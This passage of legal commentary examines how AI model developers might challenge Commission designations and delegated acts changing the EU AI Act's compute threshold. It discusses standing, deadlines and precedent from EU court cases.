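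The developer could also make a procedural argument. In 2026 the European Commission adopted detailed rules for evaluating models and for proceedings that may lead to fines, but their stated scope does not include designations or rebuttals. The developer would have to rely on general principles of EU law, such as the right to be heard, which the Technical University of Munich used successfully in the case about its microscope.

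A victory might come too late to be of much use, because many AI models would be obsolete before a court ruled on them. Amazon waited more than two years and four months for its judgment, and a lawsuit does not automatically suspend the decision it challenges. In September 2023 a judge suspended Amazon's duty to publish its archive of advertisements, but the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed this six months later because delay could undermine the law's aims for several years. For a designated model, the right to ask for reassessment after six months may be more useful than a lawsuit.

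### A number chosen by the Commission

A new threshold set by delegated act would be more open to legal challenge than the 10^25 threshold, because the Commission must stay within the power the legislature gave it. In the diesel case, the legislature had not authorized the Commission to change the limit. Article 51 does authorize it to change the compute threshold, so the General Court's reasoning in the diesel case would not justify annulling a simple change to 10^26 or 3 × 10^24. It might justify annulling a delegated act that replaced compute with a different measure, such as a company's revenue, or that made the presumption impossible to rebut.

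A developer could also argue, probably without success, that only the legislature can change the threshold. The treaty reserves essential elements for legislation, and the developer would say the threshold is one because it determines who has to obey the extra rules. But the legislature made the essential choice when it decided to regulate models with high-impact capabilities, and the number only helps to identify them.

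The Commission would be more vulnerable on the evidence. Recital 111, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces, says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. A recital is not binding, but judges use recitals to interpret a law, and this one gives them a specific standard to check. If the Commission chose 10^26 without considering that better algorithms let smaller models catch up with larger ones, its omission would resemble the failure to consider clumping in the titanium dioxide case. The Commission's Joint Research Centre gathered outside experts who produced six reports on classifying these models, including one on compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025). If the Commission used that evidence and explained its choice, a court would be unlikely to ask why it had not chosen 8 × 10^25.

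Whether anyone could bring such a case depends on whether the Commission raises or lowers the threshold. If the Commission lowered it to 3 × 10^24, a developer with a model at 5 × 10^24 would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, without waiting for a decision. The developer could therefore argue that the delegated act concerned it directly and needed no implementing measures. The Commission might reply that it had yet to rule on any rebuttal, but the duty to notify would already apply. The manufacturers in the titanium dioxide case also sued directly over a delegated act.

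That developer should sue within the deadline. In 2001 the Court of Justice refused to let Nachi Europe, a ball-bearing importer, challenge an anti-dumping duty through a national court, because the company could clearly have challenged the duty directly but missed the deadline. A developer that waited for a decision on its own model might likewise lose its plea of illegality.

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, hardly any private party could challenge the change. Developers between the old and new thresholds would lose their duties, and those above 10^26 would have the same duties as before. Safety groups would probably fail for the same reason as the three cities. A government or the Parliament could sue without showing that the change affected it, and the Parliament could also block the change by objecting before it took effect.
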